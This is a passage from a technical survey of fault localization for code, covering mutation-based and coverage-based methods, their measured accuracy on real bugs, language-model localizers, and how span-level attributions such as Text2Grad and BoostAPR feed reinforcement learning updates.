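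One more failing test shows that L4's earlier result was an accident. For [1, 0, 2, 2], the function returns 3 instead of 2. The L4 mutant also returns 3, because the overcounted subsequence does not depend on the second number. With this test added, L4's Metallaxis score drops to 0.50 while L6 stays at 1.00. MUSE then also ranks L6 first, but only by 0.30 to 0.25.

#### What counts as a kill

Metallaxis and MUSE differ most when no mutant repairs the fault. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the median of three numbers, in which one line reads `m = y` and should read `m = x`. Their only mutation operator adds or subtracts 1. On the failing input (3, 1, 5), the function returns 1 instead of 3, and the two mutants of the faulty line return 2 and 0. Metallaxis ranks the faulty line first because its mutants change the output. No mutant makes the failing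 test pass, so in MUSE $\alpha$ is zero and every line scores 0.

*Evaluating and improving fault localization* compared six definitions of a kill, ranging from any change in an exception's stack trace to a change between pass and fail. Among mutation-based methods on 395 real faults, the definition accounted for much more of the variation in results than either the formula or the choice between average and maximum. Implementations use different definitions. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* counts a test that still fails as a kill if its stack trace changes. Suppose a test asserts that the subsequence function returns 3. The same assertion fails at the same place whether the function returns 4 or 1, so a tool that ignored the error message would not count the L7 mutants that return 1 as killed.

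### What single changes cannot reach

The running example makes the method look better than it usually would, because one of the operators happens to reverse the fault. Pearson and colleagues call such faults reversible. Faults that researchers plant with mutation operators are often reversible, since a second mutation can cancel the first, but almost none of the real faults in their study could be reversed by a single mutant. Pearson and colleagues say this is why MUSE did poorly on real bugs.

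In the earlier variant of the function, the only fault is that L8 returns `dp[-1]` instead of `max(dp)`, and none of the operators can make that repair. The best mutant of L8 returns `dp[-2]`, which gives the right answer for the failing input, [1, 2, 0], but breaks two passing tests, for a Metallaxis score of 0.58. Changing `>` to `!=` on L6 changes the failing test's output and breaks only one passing test, for a score of 0.71. Metallaxis therefore ranks the correct L6 above the faulty L8.

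Language models could help by supplying a wider range of changes. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, give a model examples of real bugs and their fixes and ask it to make similar mistakes in new code. In one case, the model replaced a call that counts rows with one that counts columns, a change that no operator on symbols and constants would make. The supply of mutants can matter more than the formula. On 1,290 short programs, MUSE ranked a faulty line first for 143 with one set of model-written mutants and for 11 with another.

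However, a mutant that is useful for testing is not always useful for localization. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model takes the existing tests as input and generates faults that they miss. These mutants reveal gaps in a test suite, but a mutant that no available test kills provides no information for locating a fault.

#### Mutants that change nothing

The first L4 mutant in the table starts the outer loop at 0 instead of 1. At `i = 0` there are no earlier numbers to compare, so the inner loop does nothing and the mutant returns the same answer as the original program for every input. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and no algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants. Other mutants survive only because the tests are weak. If L7 assigned `dp[j] + 1` without taking the maximum, all five tests would give their original results, even though the function would return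 2 instead of 3 for [1, 2, 0, 3].

Neither kind does much harm to the ranking, because Metallaxis ignores mutants that no test kills and MUSE leaves them out of the average. Both kinds still waste executions. For a bug in the Unix program rm, Titcheu Chekam and colleagues generated 1,531 mutants, of which 1,203 were duplicates, 177 survived every test, and only the remaining 151 carried any information.

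#### Missing code and larger repairs

An operator that alters existing code cannot supply missing code. If L1 is absent, the empty list causes a crash at L8, and none of the remaining mutants prevents or alters the crash, so every line scores 0, whereas coverage narrowed the fault to four lines. Pearson and colleagues report that 30% of real bug fixes consist of adding new code, and that 10% of real faults involve an executable statement that the mutation tool cannot change, often because the changed program would not compile. Regardless of the test results, such statements end up at the bottom of the ranking.

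Several separate faults are less of a problem. In the version where L1 returns 1 for an empty list and L6 has the wrong operator, each fault has a mutant that repairs it. Each repair changes the result of one of the two failing tests and of no passing test, so Metallaxis ranks L1 and L6 joint first at 0.71, followed by L4 and L7 at 0.50. Coverage had ranked L6 joint third. A fault that needs two edits at once is harder to find, because one edit alone may not make any failing test pass. Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of real fixes span several statements. A partial repair can still help if it makes some of the failing tests pass or, for Metallaxis, if it changes the wrong output.

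#### The number of executions

Coverage needs one run of the test suite, while mutation analysis needs another run for every mutant. For the subsequence function, this adds 70 test executions. For the C programs of Moon and colleagues, which have 6,500 to 12,700 lines, mutation analysis used an average of 20,693 mutants per version and took five hours on ten machines, compared with several minutes on one machine for coverage methods. Pearson and colleagues used more than 100,000 CPU-hours on 3,390 faults, even after optimizations that cut the running time more than tenfold.

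The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and testing fewer mutants also saves time. Papadakis and Le Traon found no statistically significant loss when they used a random 30% of the mutants. A program of a few lines with fast tests takes little compute to analyse, but a training run would repeat the analysis for every failing sample.

### Intervention and correlation

The extra executions provide evidence of causation, whereas coverage shows only an association between a line and failure. A mutant is an intervention that changes one thing and keeps the rest of the program and the tests the same, so if the program is deterministic, the change must have caused any difference in the results. *Mutation-based graph inference for fault localization* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) uses mutants in this way to estimate which calls between functions carry an effect from the changed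 code to a failing test.

This method depends on the program behaving the same way on every run. One of the sed versions that Moon and colleagues studied allocates too little memory, and its behaviour varies from run to run. All 23,552 of its mutants appeared to change some test result, whereas in the other versions hundreds or thousands of mutants changed none.

Even in a deterministic program, showing that a particular change to a line alters a particular result does not show that the line is faulty. In the table, two mutants of correct lines make the failing test pass, and others change its output without making it pass. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLIMs*, use the term "interference mutant" for a mutant of correct code that a failing test kills. Such a mutant may make execution bypass the fault, overwrite the bad value, change how the error spreads, or produce an output that the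 test's checks fail to reject. Several of these can happen at once. In the L4 mutant, one error cancels another.

Interference mutants can lie outside the path by which the error travels from the fault to the output. L3 runs once, before the faulty comparison, so the error never passes through it. The result still depends on L3, and changing its `1` to `0` lowers every count by one and makes the failing test pass. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' argument that interference mutants can lie only on the error's path, which would limit the false leads to code downstream of the fault.

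One remedy uses a fine-tuned language model to identify interference mutants from the code and the test results, and then reduces those mutants' scores. This improved the rankings, but it reintroduces a learned judgement. The localizer would then be a less independent check on a learned attributor, because both models could make the same errors on the same code.

A more precise intervention, predicate switching, changes one step of a run instead of the program. It reruns a failing test once for each time the program evaluates a condition, and reverses the outcome of that one evaluation. On [1, 3, 3, 5], the program evaluates L6 six times. Reversing the comparison of the two 3s corrects the answer, while reversing the check in L1 does not, so the method correctly points to L6 and no other line. But reversing either of two other comparisons in L6, 3 with 1 and 5 with the second 3, also produces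 the right answer by coincidence, even though the program had decided both correctly.

The causal reading is therefore safest when a change corrects every failing test and breaks nothing, as `>` does on L6, though even then it applies only to the inputs tested. Testing a mutant also comes close to measuring credit, because the mutant is one alternative to what the model wrote and running the tests gives its reward directly. But a mutation operator chooses the alternative by rule, however unlikely the model would be to write it, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A model that had written something else on L4 might also have written a different L6 to go with it.

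## How accurately these methods find real bugs

Researchers measure accuracy on bugs that programmers have already fixed. They run a method on the faulty version and check how highly it ranks the lines that the fix changed or deleted. The two usual measures are Top-N and the EXAM score. Top-N is the share of bugs for which at least one faulty line is among the N highest-ranked lines. The EXAM score is the share of the program that someone reading down the ranking has covered on reaching the first faulty line:

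$$\text{EXAM} = \frac{r}{L}$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the highest-ranked faulty line and $L$ is the number of lines, so a lower score is better.

When lines tie, $r$ depends on the order in which someone happens to read them. Zou and colleagues therefore use its expected value under random tie-breaking. If the tie starts at position $s$ and contains $t$ lines, $f$ of them faulty, their formula simplifies to

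$$r = s + \frac{t-f}{f+1}$$

In the subsequence function, coverage ranks L7 first and ties the faulty L6 with L5, so L6 has rank $r = 2 + 1/2 = 2.5$. That succeeds under Top-3 but fails under Top-1, and the EXAM score is 2.5/8, or 0.31. Metallaxis ranks L6 first, for an EXAM score of 0.125.

A good EXAM score can still mean a lot of reading in a large program. For example, a score of 0.04 in a program of 10,000 lines means reading 400 lines. Zou and colleagues consider Top-N more meaningful because a developer looks at perhaps five or ten suggestions and an automatic repair tool at about 200, while the average EXAM score depends mostly on ranks below that. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said they would find a localizer useful only if it put the fault in the top 10.

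The EXAM score can also favour a method that locates few bugs. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*, predicate switching had the best average score, 0.0001, although it put only 7% of the bugs in its top 10. The average left out every bug the method failed to locate.

### What matters for an automatic update

A repair tool can work with a mediocre ranking because it tests each edit it tries and discards the ones that fail. A training update applies the whole penalty at once without such a check, so the important measure is the share of the penalty that falls on faulty code.

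Neither measure gives this share directly. If all the penalty goes to the top-ranked line, Top-1 is the share of updates that hit the fault. If the penalty is proportional to the scores, the gaps between scores matter as well. In the subsequence function, Metallaxis ranks the faulty line first, but if the lines are of equal length, about two thirds of a proportional penalty still falls on correct code.

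Top-1 is therefore the most relevant published figure. Top-5 is useful for a more cautious scheme that divides the penalty equally among the five highest-ranked lines. This scheme would penalize the fault more often, but a single faulty line would receive only a fifth of the penalty.

### Artificial and real faults

For years, researchers compared localizers mostly on faults they had planted themselves. Pearson and colleagues tested whether the conclusions hold for real bugs, using Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. Each entry has the faulty version, the fixed version, and the developers' tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug.

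Pearson and colleagues compared seven methods on 310 of these bugs and 2,995 artificial ones. They made the artificial bugs by mutating the lines that the real fixes had changed, so both kinds were in the same places and were tested with the same test suites. The methods were Metallaxis, MUSE, and the coverage formulas Tarantula, Ochiai, DStar, Barinel and Op2 (also called Naish2).

Earlier papers had compared ten pairs of these methods and reported which method in each pair was better. Seven of the ten results were replicated on the artificial faults, although most of the differences were negligible in size. None was replicated on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six pairs showed no significant difference.

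| Method | EXAM, artificial faults | EXAM, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 (Naish2) | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Metallaxis fell from first place to sixth. On a typical real bug it ranked the fault slightly higher than the other methods did, but its failures were more extreme, probably in part because it had no mutants for some faulty lines. MUSE's accuracy fell the most because few real faults are reversible.

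Naish2 also did worse on the real faults than single-fault theory might suggest. Ochiai's EXAM score was significantly better, though the margin was small. When a bug spans several lines, a failing test may execute only some of them, and Naish2 then ranks the missed lines very low.

The choice of formula explained at most 2% of the variation in EXAM scores that was not due to the bug itself. The difference between real and artificial faults mattered much more, and it remained when Pearson and colleagues looked only at real faults confined to one line, which should most resemble artificial ones. A localizer's score on artificial faults is therefore weak evidence of how well it will locate real ones.

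### Accuracy at the level of lines

Three studies report Top-N results for individual lines in real programs. Zou and colleagues ran eleven methods on 357 Defects4J bugs, in projects that average 138,000 lines. The Python study repeated much of their design on 135 bugs from 13 projects, including the data library pandas and the web framework Tornado. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues tested Metallaxis and MUSE on 30 bugs from CoREBench, a collection of complex faults in GNU command-line programs such as `grep` and `tail`.

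Each cell below gives Top-1, Top-5 and Top-10 as percentages of the bugs:

| Method | Java (357 bugs) | Python (135 bugs) | C (30 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 4 / 31 / 44 | 12 / 43 / 54 | – |
| DStar | 5 / 31 / 43 | 11 / 42 / 54 | – |
| Metallaxis | 6 / 29 / 36 | 10 / 30 / 37 | 10 / 30 / 50 |
| MUSE | 7 / 16 / 19 | 6 / 25 / 32 | 13 / 27 / 47 |
| Predicate switching | 1 / 6 / 6 | 3 / 7 / 7 | – |
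| Stack trace | 6 / 11 / 11 | 0 / 6 / 13 | – |
| Combination | 20 / 47 / 57 | 20 / 49 / 60 | – |

No single method ranks a faulty line first for more than 13% of the bugs. Coverage-based ranking places a faulty line in the top ten much more often than it places one first, and Zou and colleagues attribute its low Top-1 result partly to ties.

Mutation analysis does better when its operators can change the faulty code. At least one mutant altered a faulty line in 74 of the Python bugs, and on those bugs the mutation-based methods averaged 14% for Top-1 and 63% for Top-10, compared with 12% and 57% for coverage. Predicate switching did well on the 29 Python bugs where reversing one condition made a failing test pass, scoring 31% for Top-5 compared with 20% for coverage, but it usually returned nothing on the rest.

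The C results come from a small sample, and the search was easier because the rankings covered only the source file containing each program's main function. But Titcheu Chekam and colleagues ranked each tied fault last in its tie, which lowers the scores. Even within that one file, Metallaxis ranked the first faulty line of one bug in `ls` 905th, and MUSE ranked it 833rd.

The stack-trace method scores a line higher the closer its function is to the point of a crash. Its Top-1 result of 6% in Java is partly an artefact of how ties are ranked. In 20 of the Java bugs, the fix replaced or removed the whole body of a short method, so every line of the method counted as faulty. The stack trace gives all the lines of a method the same score, and the formula above ranks a tie made up entirely of faulty lines at its first position.

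#### Combining methods

The methods tend to succeed on different bugs. Ochiai's and Metallaxis's ranks for the faulty line had almost no correlation ($r^2 = 0.001$) across bugs where at least one of them ranked it in the top 100. Zou and colleagues therefore trained a model to combine the scores of all eleven methods. Tested on bugs it had not seen, the model ranked a faulty line first for 72 of the 357 bugs, three times as many as the best single method. This fell to 52 without the mutation-based methods and to 61 without coverage.

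A combination that learns from labelled bugs needs training, although its inputs still come mostly from running programs. A simpler combination, a weighted average of the scores, did nearly as well in Python, reaching 18% for Top-1 and 59% for Top-10. It gave coverage methods a weight of 3, mutation-based methods a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. These weights reflected results on the same bugs, which may have improved its scores a little.

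The extra accuracy is expensive:

| Method | Java, average per bug | Python, average per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Stack trace | 1.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Coverage | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Mutation | 80 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Combination | 95 minutes | 7.3 hours |

Mutation analysis took about 25 times as long as coverage in both languages. For generated functions, this ratio is more informative than the times themselves, which are for whole projects with large test suites.

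### How the evaluations flatter the methods

A localizer depends on its tests, and many of the tests in Defects4J did not exist when the bugs were reported. Rafi, Chen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, traced the history of 1,655 tests that expose bugs in Defects4J. Developers had added 55% of them after the bug report and changed another 22%. In one case, a library that reads command-line options mistook the value `-something` for an option. No test failed when the bug was reported, and the developers added a test with that input as part of the fix.

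Such a test isolates the fault better than a test written without knowledge of it. Rafi and colleagues reran the coverage methods on the last version before each bug report and compared the results with those for the version in Defects4J. The table gives the number of bugs for which Ochiai ranked a faulty line first or in the top five:

| Bugs | Version | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 whose tests developers changed after the report | before the report | 3 | 3 |
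| | Defects4J | 49 | 70 |
| 105 whose tests stayed the same | before the report | 2 | 6 |
| | Defects4J | 10 | 26 |

The drop probably overstates the effect of the tests alone. A test that failed before the report may have failed for an unrelated reason, and no method could then have used it to find the reported bug. The drop for unchanged tests also shows that something else differed between the versions, such as the code that prepares the tests to run. Within the Defects4J version, though, Ochiai ranked a faulty line first for 42% of the bugs with changed tests and only 10% of those with unchanged ones.

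The 42% is also far above the 4% that Zou and colleagues found for the same formula on an overlapping set of bugs. Different treatment of ties might explain part of the gap. Top-1 figures from different studies are safe to compare only if the studies count success in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, the tests exist before the model writes its program, so none is tailored to a particular bug. The lower figures are the fairer guide in that respect. But a training task's tests all target that program, so when one fails, the fault is almost always there, unless the test itself is wrong. This makes a failing test more informative than it would be in a large project.

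The Python study had a different advantage. To save time, it ran only test files that contained a failing test or directly used a module with a faulty line, and identifying the second group requires already knowing where the fault is. This seems to have had little effect on the results. When the experimenters added the other relevant tests for a sample of seven bugs, only one result moved into or out of the top 10.

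#### Fixes that span several lines

All three line-level studies count a bug as located when any one of its faulty lines ranks highly enough. This makes sense for a person, who can often work out the rest from one line, but it also makes the task easier. The 135 Python bugs have 799 faulty lines, about six each, and each bug's score depends only on its highest-ranked faulty line.

Pearson and colleagues also measured how often the methods found half or all of the faulty lines of a bug. The figures are percentages of 395 bugs:

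| Method | Any line, Top-5 / Top-10 | Half the lines, Top-5 / Top-10 | All lines, Top-5 / Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DStar | 30 / 39 | 18 / 26 | 17 / 23 |
| Metallaxis | 29 / 39 | 18 / 27 | 16 / 22 |
| Hybrid of coverage and mutation | 36 / 45 | 23 / 31 | 19 / 26 |

The stricter figures are often the relevant ones for a training update. If a mistake consists of three lines and the penalty falls on one, the update discourages only that line.

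#### Missing code

An omission fault is missing code rather than a faulty line, so evaluators have to decide which lines count as correct. Zou and colleagues use the line right after the place where the fix inserted code. The Python study also accepts the line right before the insertion, if both lines are in the same scope, such as a function. Pearson and colleagues checked the omissions by hand and accepted every place where the insertion would have worked.

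These rules suit a reader who needs to know where to look, but a reinforcement learning update penalises the tokens at that location. Suppose again that the subsequence function is missing its empty check in L1. Under Zou and colleagues' rule, L2 then counts as faulty. Coverage ties L2 with three other lines for first place, so its expected rank is 2.5, which counts as a Top-3 success.

Only the first token of L2 should be penalised, because the missing check should have started there. The rest of L2 is correct, and so are the three lines that tie with it. Penalising the line before the missing code would be even worse, since the model had finished that line before making the mistake. A Top-N success on an omission fault can therefore correspond to an update that penalises almost only correct code.

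### Language models as fault localizers

A language model can also locate a fault by reading the code, with or without test results. Many of these systems rank whole methods or functions instead of lines. Shi, Li and Chen (2025) describe one such system, FaR-Loc, in *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*. A language model reads the failing test and the stack trace and describes in a sentence or two what has stopped working. A smaller model then searches the methods that the failing tests ran and retrieves those whose code matches the description, and the language model ranks them.

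On 395 Defects4J bugs, FaR-Loc's Top-1 for finding the faulty method was 9.1% and 14.6% higher than that of two earlier language-model systems, and it also outperformed the coverage-based techniques. But finding a faulty method is much easier than finding a faulty line. In the study by Zou and colleagues, Ochiai ranked a faulty method first for 26% of the bugs and a faulty line first for 4%. Method-level localization also doesn't help when a program consists of one function, because marking the whole function as faulty gives every token the same weight, as GRPO already does.

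#### Short programs

Code by beginners is probably the closest match to generated functions in the published research. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program*, compared 13 language models with coverage-based and mutation-based fault localization on short programs from online programming platforms, using 503 programs from each of three collections. The models received the source code with numbered lines and a prompt to explain the program's purpose, list the suspicious lines and rank them.

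The first collection, Codeflaws, contains C programs that people submitted to the competition site Codeforces. The programs average 36 lines and 43 tests. A selection of the results:

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 110 (22%) | 280 (56%) |
| GPT-4o | 101 (20%) | 287 (57%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 (20%) | 240 (48%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 99 (20%) | 291 (58%) |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8 (2%) | 89 (18%) |
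| Coverage, Ochiai formula | 13 (3%) | 106 (21%) |
| Mutation, Ochiai formula | 3 (1%) | 75 (15%) |

In a 36-line program with one faulty line, one line picked at random would be the faulty one 3% of the time, and five would include it 14% of the time. On these programs, coverage did no better than chance for Top-1, and mutation did no better for either Top-1 or Top-5. Ties are a likely cause of the coverage result, as in other short programs.

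Mutation should be less affected by this, and its poor result may come from the choice of mutants, which made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, matched the Top-1 result of o3, a far stronger model from 2025. Since language models of such different ability all score near 20%, something other than ability is probably limiting them. One possible explanation is that several lines would be reasonable places for a fix, but the collection counts only the line the programmer changed as correct.

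o3 did much better on the second collection, Condefects. It ranked the faulty line first for 312 of 503 Java programs (62%) and in the top five for 409 (81%). These programs are about as long as those in Codeflaws, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Xu and colleagues also found that each kind of method located some faults that the others missed. This is one reason to keep execution-based methods even where language models are more accurate on average. Another is that execution-based methods don't rely on learned judgement.

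#### Contamination

A model may score well on a public bug because its training data included the fix. This is a concern for Defects4J, whose projects and fixes have been online for years. FaR-Loc also did better than the methods it was compared with on 226 more bugs from a later release, but those bugs are just as public.

Codeflaws also has a problem with training-data overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly described the task when asked about one of the Codeforces problems used in the benchmark. Condefects was meant to reduce the overlap by using programs from September 2023, but Xu and colleagues list June 2024 as the end of o3's training data, so o3 could have seen them.

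The third collection, BugT, is the best safeguard against contamination because its programs come from a teaching platform on a university's internal network. The language models generally outperformed coverage-based and mutation-based methods there too, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. It also does not easily explain why o3 did much worse on Codeflaws, which is older and better known, than on Condefects.

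### The accuracy a training method could expect

People wrote the real bugs in all of these studies, and a language model's mistakes may be distributed differently. The short programs come from BugT, which keeps only submissions that differ by a single line from a correct version by the same person, so each has a small fault in a definite place. A model in training also produces programs that use the wrong algorithm throughout, for which no ranking of lines can be correct. The published figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a model's samples.

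With that reservation, the table gives estimates of the share of a penalty that would reach the fault, assuming that each program has one faulty line and that all lines have the same number of tokens. The share is Top-1 if the top-ranked line takes the whole penalty, and Top-5 divided by five if the top five lines split it equally.

| Localizer and bugs | All on the top line | Split over five lines |
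|---|---|---|
| Ochiai, Java projects | 4% | 6% |
| Ochiai, Python projects | 12% | 9% |
| Metallaxis, Java projects | 6% | 6% |
| Metallaxis, Python projects | 10% | 6% |
| Combination, Java and Python projects | 20% | 9–10% |
| Ochiai, Codeflaws | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI o3, Codeflaws | 20% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3, Condefects | 62% | 16% |

GRPO's uniform weights would put 3% of the penalty on the faulty line of a 36-line program, so for short programs like those in Codeflaws, coverage is almost no improvement over using no localizer. The gain is much greater in a large project, where uniform weights would put only a tiny fraction of the penalty on any one line. But even the best combination of execution-based methods chooses a correct line only four times out of five.

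Language models are the most accurate method for short programs, with a Top-1 accuracy between 20% and 62% for o3. Newer models are considerably stronger and probably do better. Even at 62%, a method that put the whole penalty on the top-ranked line would penalize correct code in more than a third of its updates.

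## How models learn to attribute failure to spans

The language models that located faults best in short programs had no special training for the task. A training method can prompt such a model directly, or it can train a smaller model on examples of good and bad code, so that judging every sample takes little compute. Three recent systems cover this range.

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a critique of an answer and mark the spans that the critique concerns. It applies this method to summaries and question answering as well as code. *BoostAPR* trains a model to score the edited lines of a patch, using labels that come mainly from stack traces. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* uses Claude Opus 4.8 to diagnose generated web applications, instead of training an attributor, and converts the diagnoses into token weights. This method can be called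 diagnostic weighting.

| | Text2Grad | BoostAPR | Diagnostic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributor | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion), fine-tuned | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted |
| Input | problem and program | patch | request, requirements and program |
| Training labels | GPT-4o's critiques and spans | test results and stack traces | none |
| Output | critique with good and poor spans | a score for each edited span | list of faults with quoted code |
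| Use in the update | token rewards of +1, −1 or 0 | shares of the patch's reward | token weights of 3, 1.5 or 1 |

### What the attributors read

When GPT-4o labels a program for Text2Grad, its prompt contains the problem, the program and the test result. If the program failed, the prompt also contains the test and the error output. The reward model trained on these labels receives only the problem and the program. For the subsequence function, GPT-4o's prompt would show that [1, 3, 3, 5] returned 4 instead of 3, but the reward model would have to detect the conflict between `>=` and "strictly increasing" without that result.

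BoostAPR's attributor receives even less information. A patch lists the lines to delete and add, with file headers and a few unchanged lines around each change. BoostAPR divides it into edit-line spans, which are unbroken runs of added or deleted lines. For each span, the attributor receives the edit, the surrounding lines, the file path and the span's position in the patch. It does not receive the bug report or the test output, so its attributions must depend largely on what successful edits tend to look like.

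A second model in BoostAPR scores the patch as a whole, and by design it too reads only the patch. The trained system fixed 40.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, when the second model read the patch alone, and 38.9% when it also read the full context. *BoostAPR* hypothesises that a model given the bug description learns to recognise easy bugs instead of good patches.

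Claude receives the most information in diagnostic weighting, where it gets the request, the complete source code and a list of requirements. Some requirements concern the page when it loads, and others what happens after a click or other input. Claude works out what a click would do from the code, without running the application, and its instructions forbid it to claim that it has used a browser.

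None of these systems runs a test suite on the policy's samples during reinforcement learning. The overall reward also comes from a model that reads the text. Execution affects the update only through the labels used earlier to train the attributor, and in diagnostic weighting it has no effect. A fault localizer that runs tests on each program would therefore provide evidence that the attributor has not used.

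### Where the labels come from

For code, Wang and colleagues took nearly 10,000 solutions to problems from KodCode, a collection of 447,000 programming problems with solutions and tests. GPT-4o reasoned about each solution, wrote a critique, and then quoted the spans that supported it. A program checked that each quoted span occurred in the solution, and fewer than 1% failed. Labelling the code data cost about $21.

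GPT-4o is instructed to pick out the best and worst phrases in summaries, whereas in code it is instructed to pick out segments that cause errors and segments that work but could be improved. The working segments appear to supply the +1 labels, so a positive reward may go to code that GPT-4o flagged for improvement.

Missing code is also hard to attribute to a span. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the program should decide whether two strings of parentheses balance when joined in at least one order. The faulty program never joins them. The reward model's critique correctly describes the missing checks but marks an existing loop over the first string. That mark is useful if the loop needs to be replaced, but the missing checks might belong elsewhere.

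#### Labels from stack traces

BoostAPR takes its labels from execution. It samples four patches for each training problem and runs the tests. If a patch passes, every edited span in it gets a positive label. If it fails, the label depends on what the failure left behind:

| Evidence | Label | Share of 9,248 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A failing assertion with a stack trace | negative for edited spans on the failing path | 62% |
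| A stack trace without a clear assertion | lower scores for edited functions that appear in it | 27% |
| The patch could not be applied | the same label for every span | 11% |

A stack trace lists the function calls that were still in progress when the program stopped. This often leads close to the fault when the program crashes, but it can miss the fault completely when the program returns a wrong answer. Suppose a test asserts that the subsequence function returns 3 for [1, 3, 3, 5]. By the time the assertion fails, the function has already returned 4, so the trace contains the test but not the function. If L1 is missing instead, the trace for the empty list points to L8, which is correct code.

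Stack traces performed poorly at locating faults in whole projects. BoostAPR's task is easier because it chooses among the few places that a patch changed, but a correct edit can still lie on the failing path. *BoostAPR* describes one failure in which the trained model identified the main fault in the plotting library matplotlib and edited the right file, but missed a necessary change in a second file. No span of that patch contains the mistake, so if a training patch failed in this way, the labelling rule could mark its correct edit as bad.

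The positive labels have the opposite weakness. A passing patch may include an edit that does nothing, or one that causes harm the tests don't detect, and that edit gets the same label as the one that fixed the bug.

#### What the comparison teaches

The attributor learns from pairs made up of a span $\ell^+$ from a passing patch and a negatively labelled span $\ell^-$ from a failing patch. Training minimizes

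$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(z(\ell^+) - z(\ell^-)\big)$$

where $z$ is the score the attributor gives to a span and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the good span's score rises above the bad span's.

In use, however, the attributor has to compare spans within one patch, and no training pair contains such a comparison. All edits in a passing patch count as positive, and all spans drawn from a failing patch count as negative. An attributor could therefore do well in training by recognising the style of passing patches, without learning which edit in a patch matters. It may learn that too, since an edit that fixes a bug probably looks different from an incidental one, but the loss does not require it.

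Diagnostic weighting needs no labels because it relies on Claude's general ability to read code. Human judgement enters through the rules for writing requirements and grading violations. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, a paper from Ant Group, uses a program to find Claude's quotations in the source, first by exact match, then by ignoring differences in spacing, and finally by matching smaller fragments.

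### How a judgement becomes an update

Text2Grad gives every token in a good span a reward of +1, every token in a poor span −1, and every other token 0. Unlike the token weights described earlier, which only scale an advantage, these values are themselves rewards. They can therefore penalise a poor span in an otherwise excellent program, and they still have an effect when every sample for a prompt fails. But test results don't contribute to the reward during this stage, so if the reward model marks correct code as poor, nothing else in the reward offsets the error.

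The blame also spreads beyond the marked span. Text2Grad uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, in which a token's advantage includes the rewards of later tokens. If one ignores the baseline, as Wang and colleagues do in their own analysis, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the reward of token $k$ and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount, typically about 0.95. Suppose the reward model marks the ten tokens of L6 as poor and nothing else. The first token of L6 then has an advantage of −8.0 and the last −1.0. A token 20 places before L6 has −2.9, although the reward model found no fault with it, and tokens after L6 have 0. The baseline reduces these numbers to the extent that it predicts them. Passing blame backwards makes sense when an early choice, such as the wrong algorithm, leads to a later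 mistake. Here it penalises the correct loops in L4 and L5.

BoostAPR also uses PPO, so credit spreads backwards there too. Its attributor, however, only divides up a reward that the second model has already set. If that model gives the patch a score of $S$, and span $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ tokens, each token in the span receives

$$r_t = S\,\frac{w_\ell}{n_\ell}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{z_\ell/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/0.5}}$$

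The exponentials turn the span scores into shares that add up to 1. If a patch has two spans with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the first receives 73% of the reward and the second 27%. Headers and unchanged lines receive none directly.

A high span score means that the edit looks like part of a successful patch, so the shares measure credit rather than blame. When $S$ is positive, a suspicious edit receives little of the reward, and less than the baseline, as intended. When $S$ is negative, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the edit that looks best and little on the suspicious one. This may be rare, because the second model learns from targets that add points for a patch that applies and for each test it passes, and subtract a little for large edits. Negative scores should therefore arise mainly for patches that can't be applied. *BoostAPR* does not discuss the case of negative $S$.

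#### Weights that depend on the sign

Diagnostic weighting keeps GRPO's advantage and changes its strength from token to token. The weights depend on whether the application did better or worse than the group average:

| Code | Below average | Average or better |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted in a diagnosis | 3 | 1 |
| Related to quoted code | 1.5 | 1 |
| All other code | 1 | 1.2 |

With an advantage of −0.75, quoted tokens receive −2.25, related tokens −1.13 and the rest −0.75. With an advantage of +0.3, the diagnosed code receives +0.30 and the rest +0.36. The rule therefore still reinforces a known bug, but less strongly than the code around it.

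*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* illustrates the attribution with a constructed poker quiz that should display the player's accuracy. The quiz counts an answer only if it is correct, so after the first correct answer it shows 100%, however many wrong answers came before. The fault is one statement that belongs outside an `if` block. The sample diagnosis quotes the entire block, including a correct comparison and a correct score update. The enclosing function, the function that displays the accuracy and the code that responds to the click all count as related. The quiz would still score 0.904 out of 1, probably above its group's average, in which case the training update would make the faulty block more likely.

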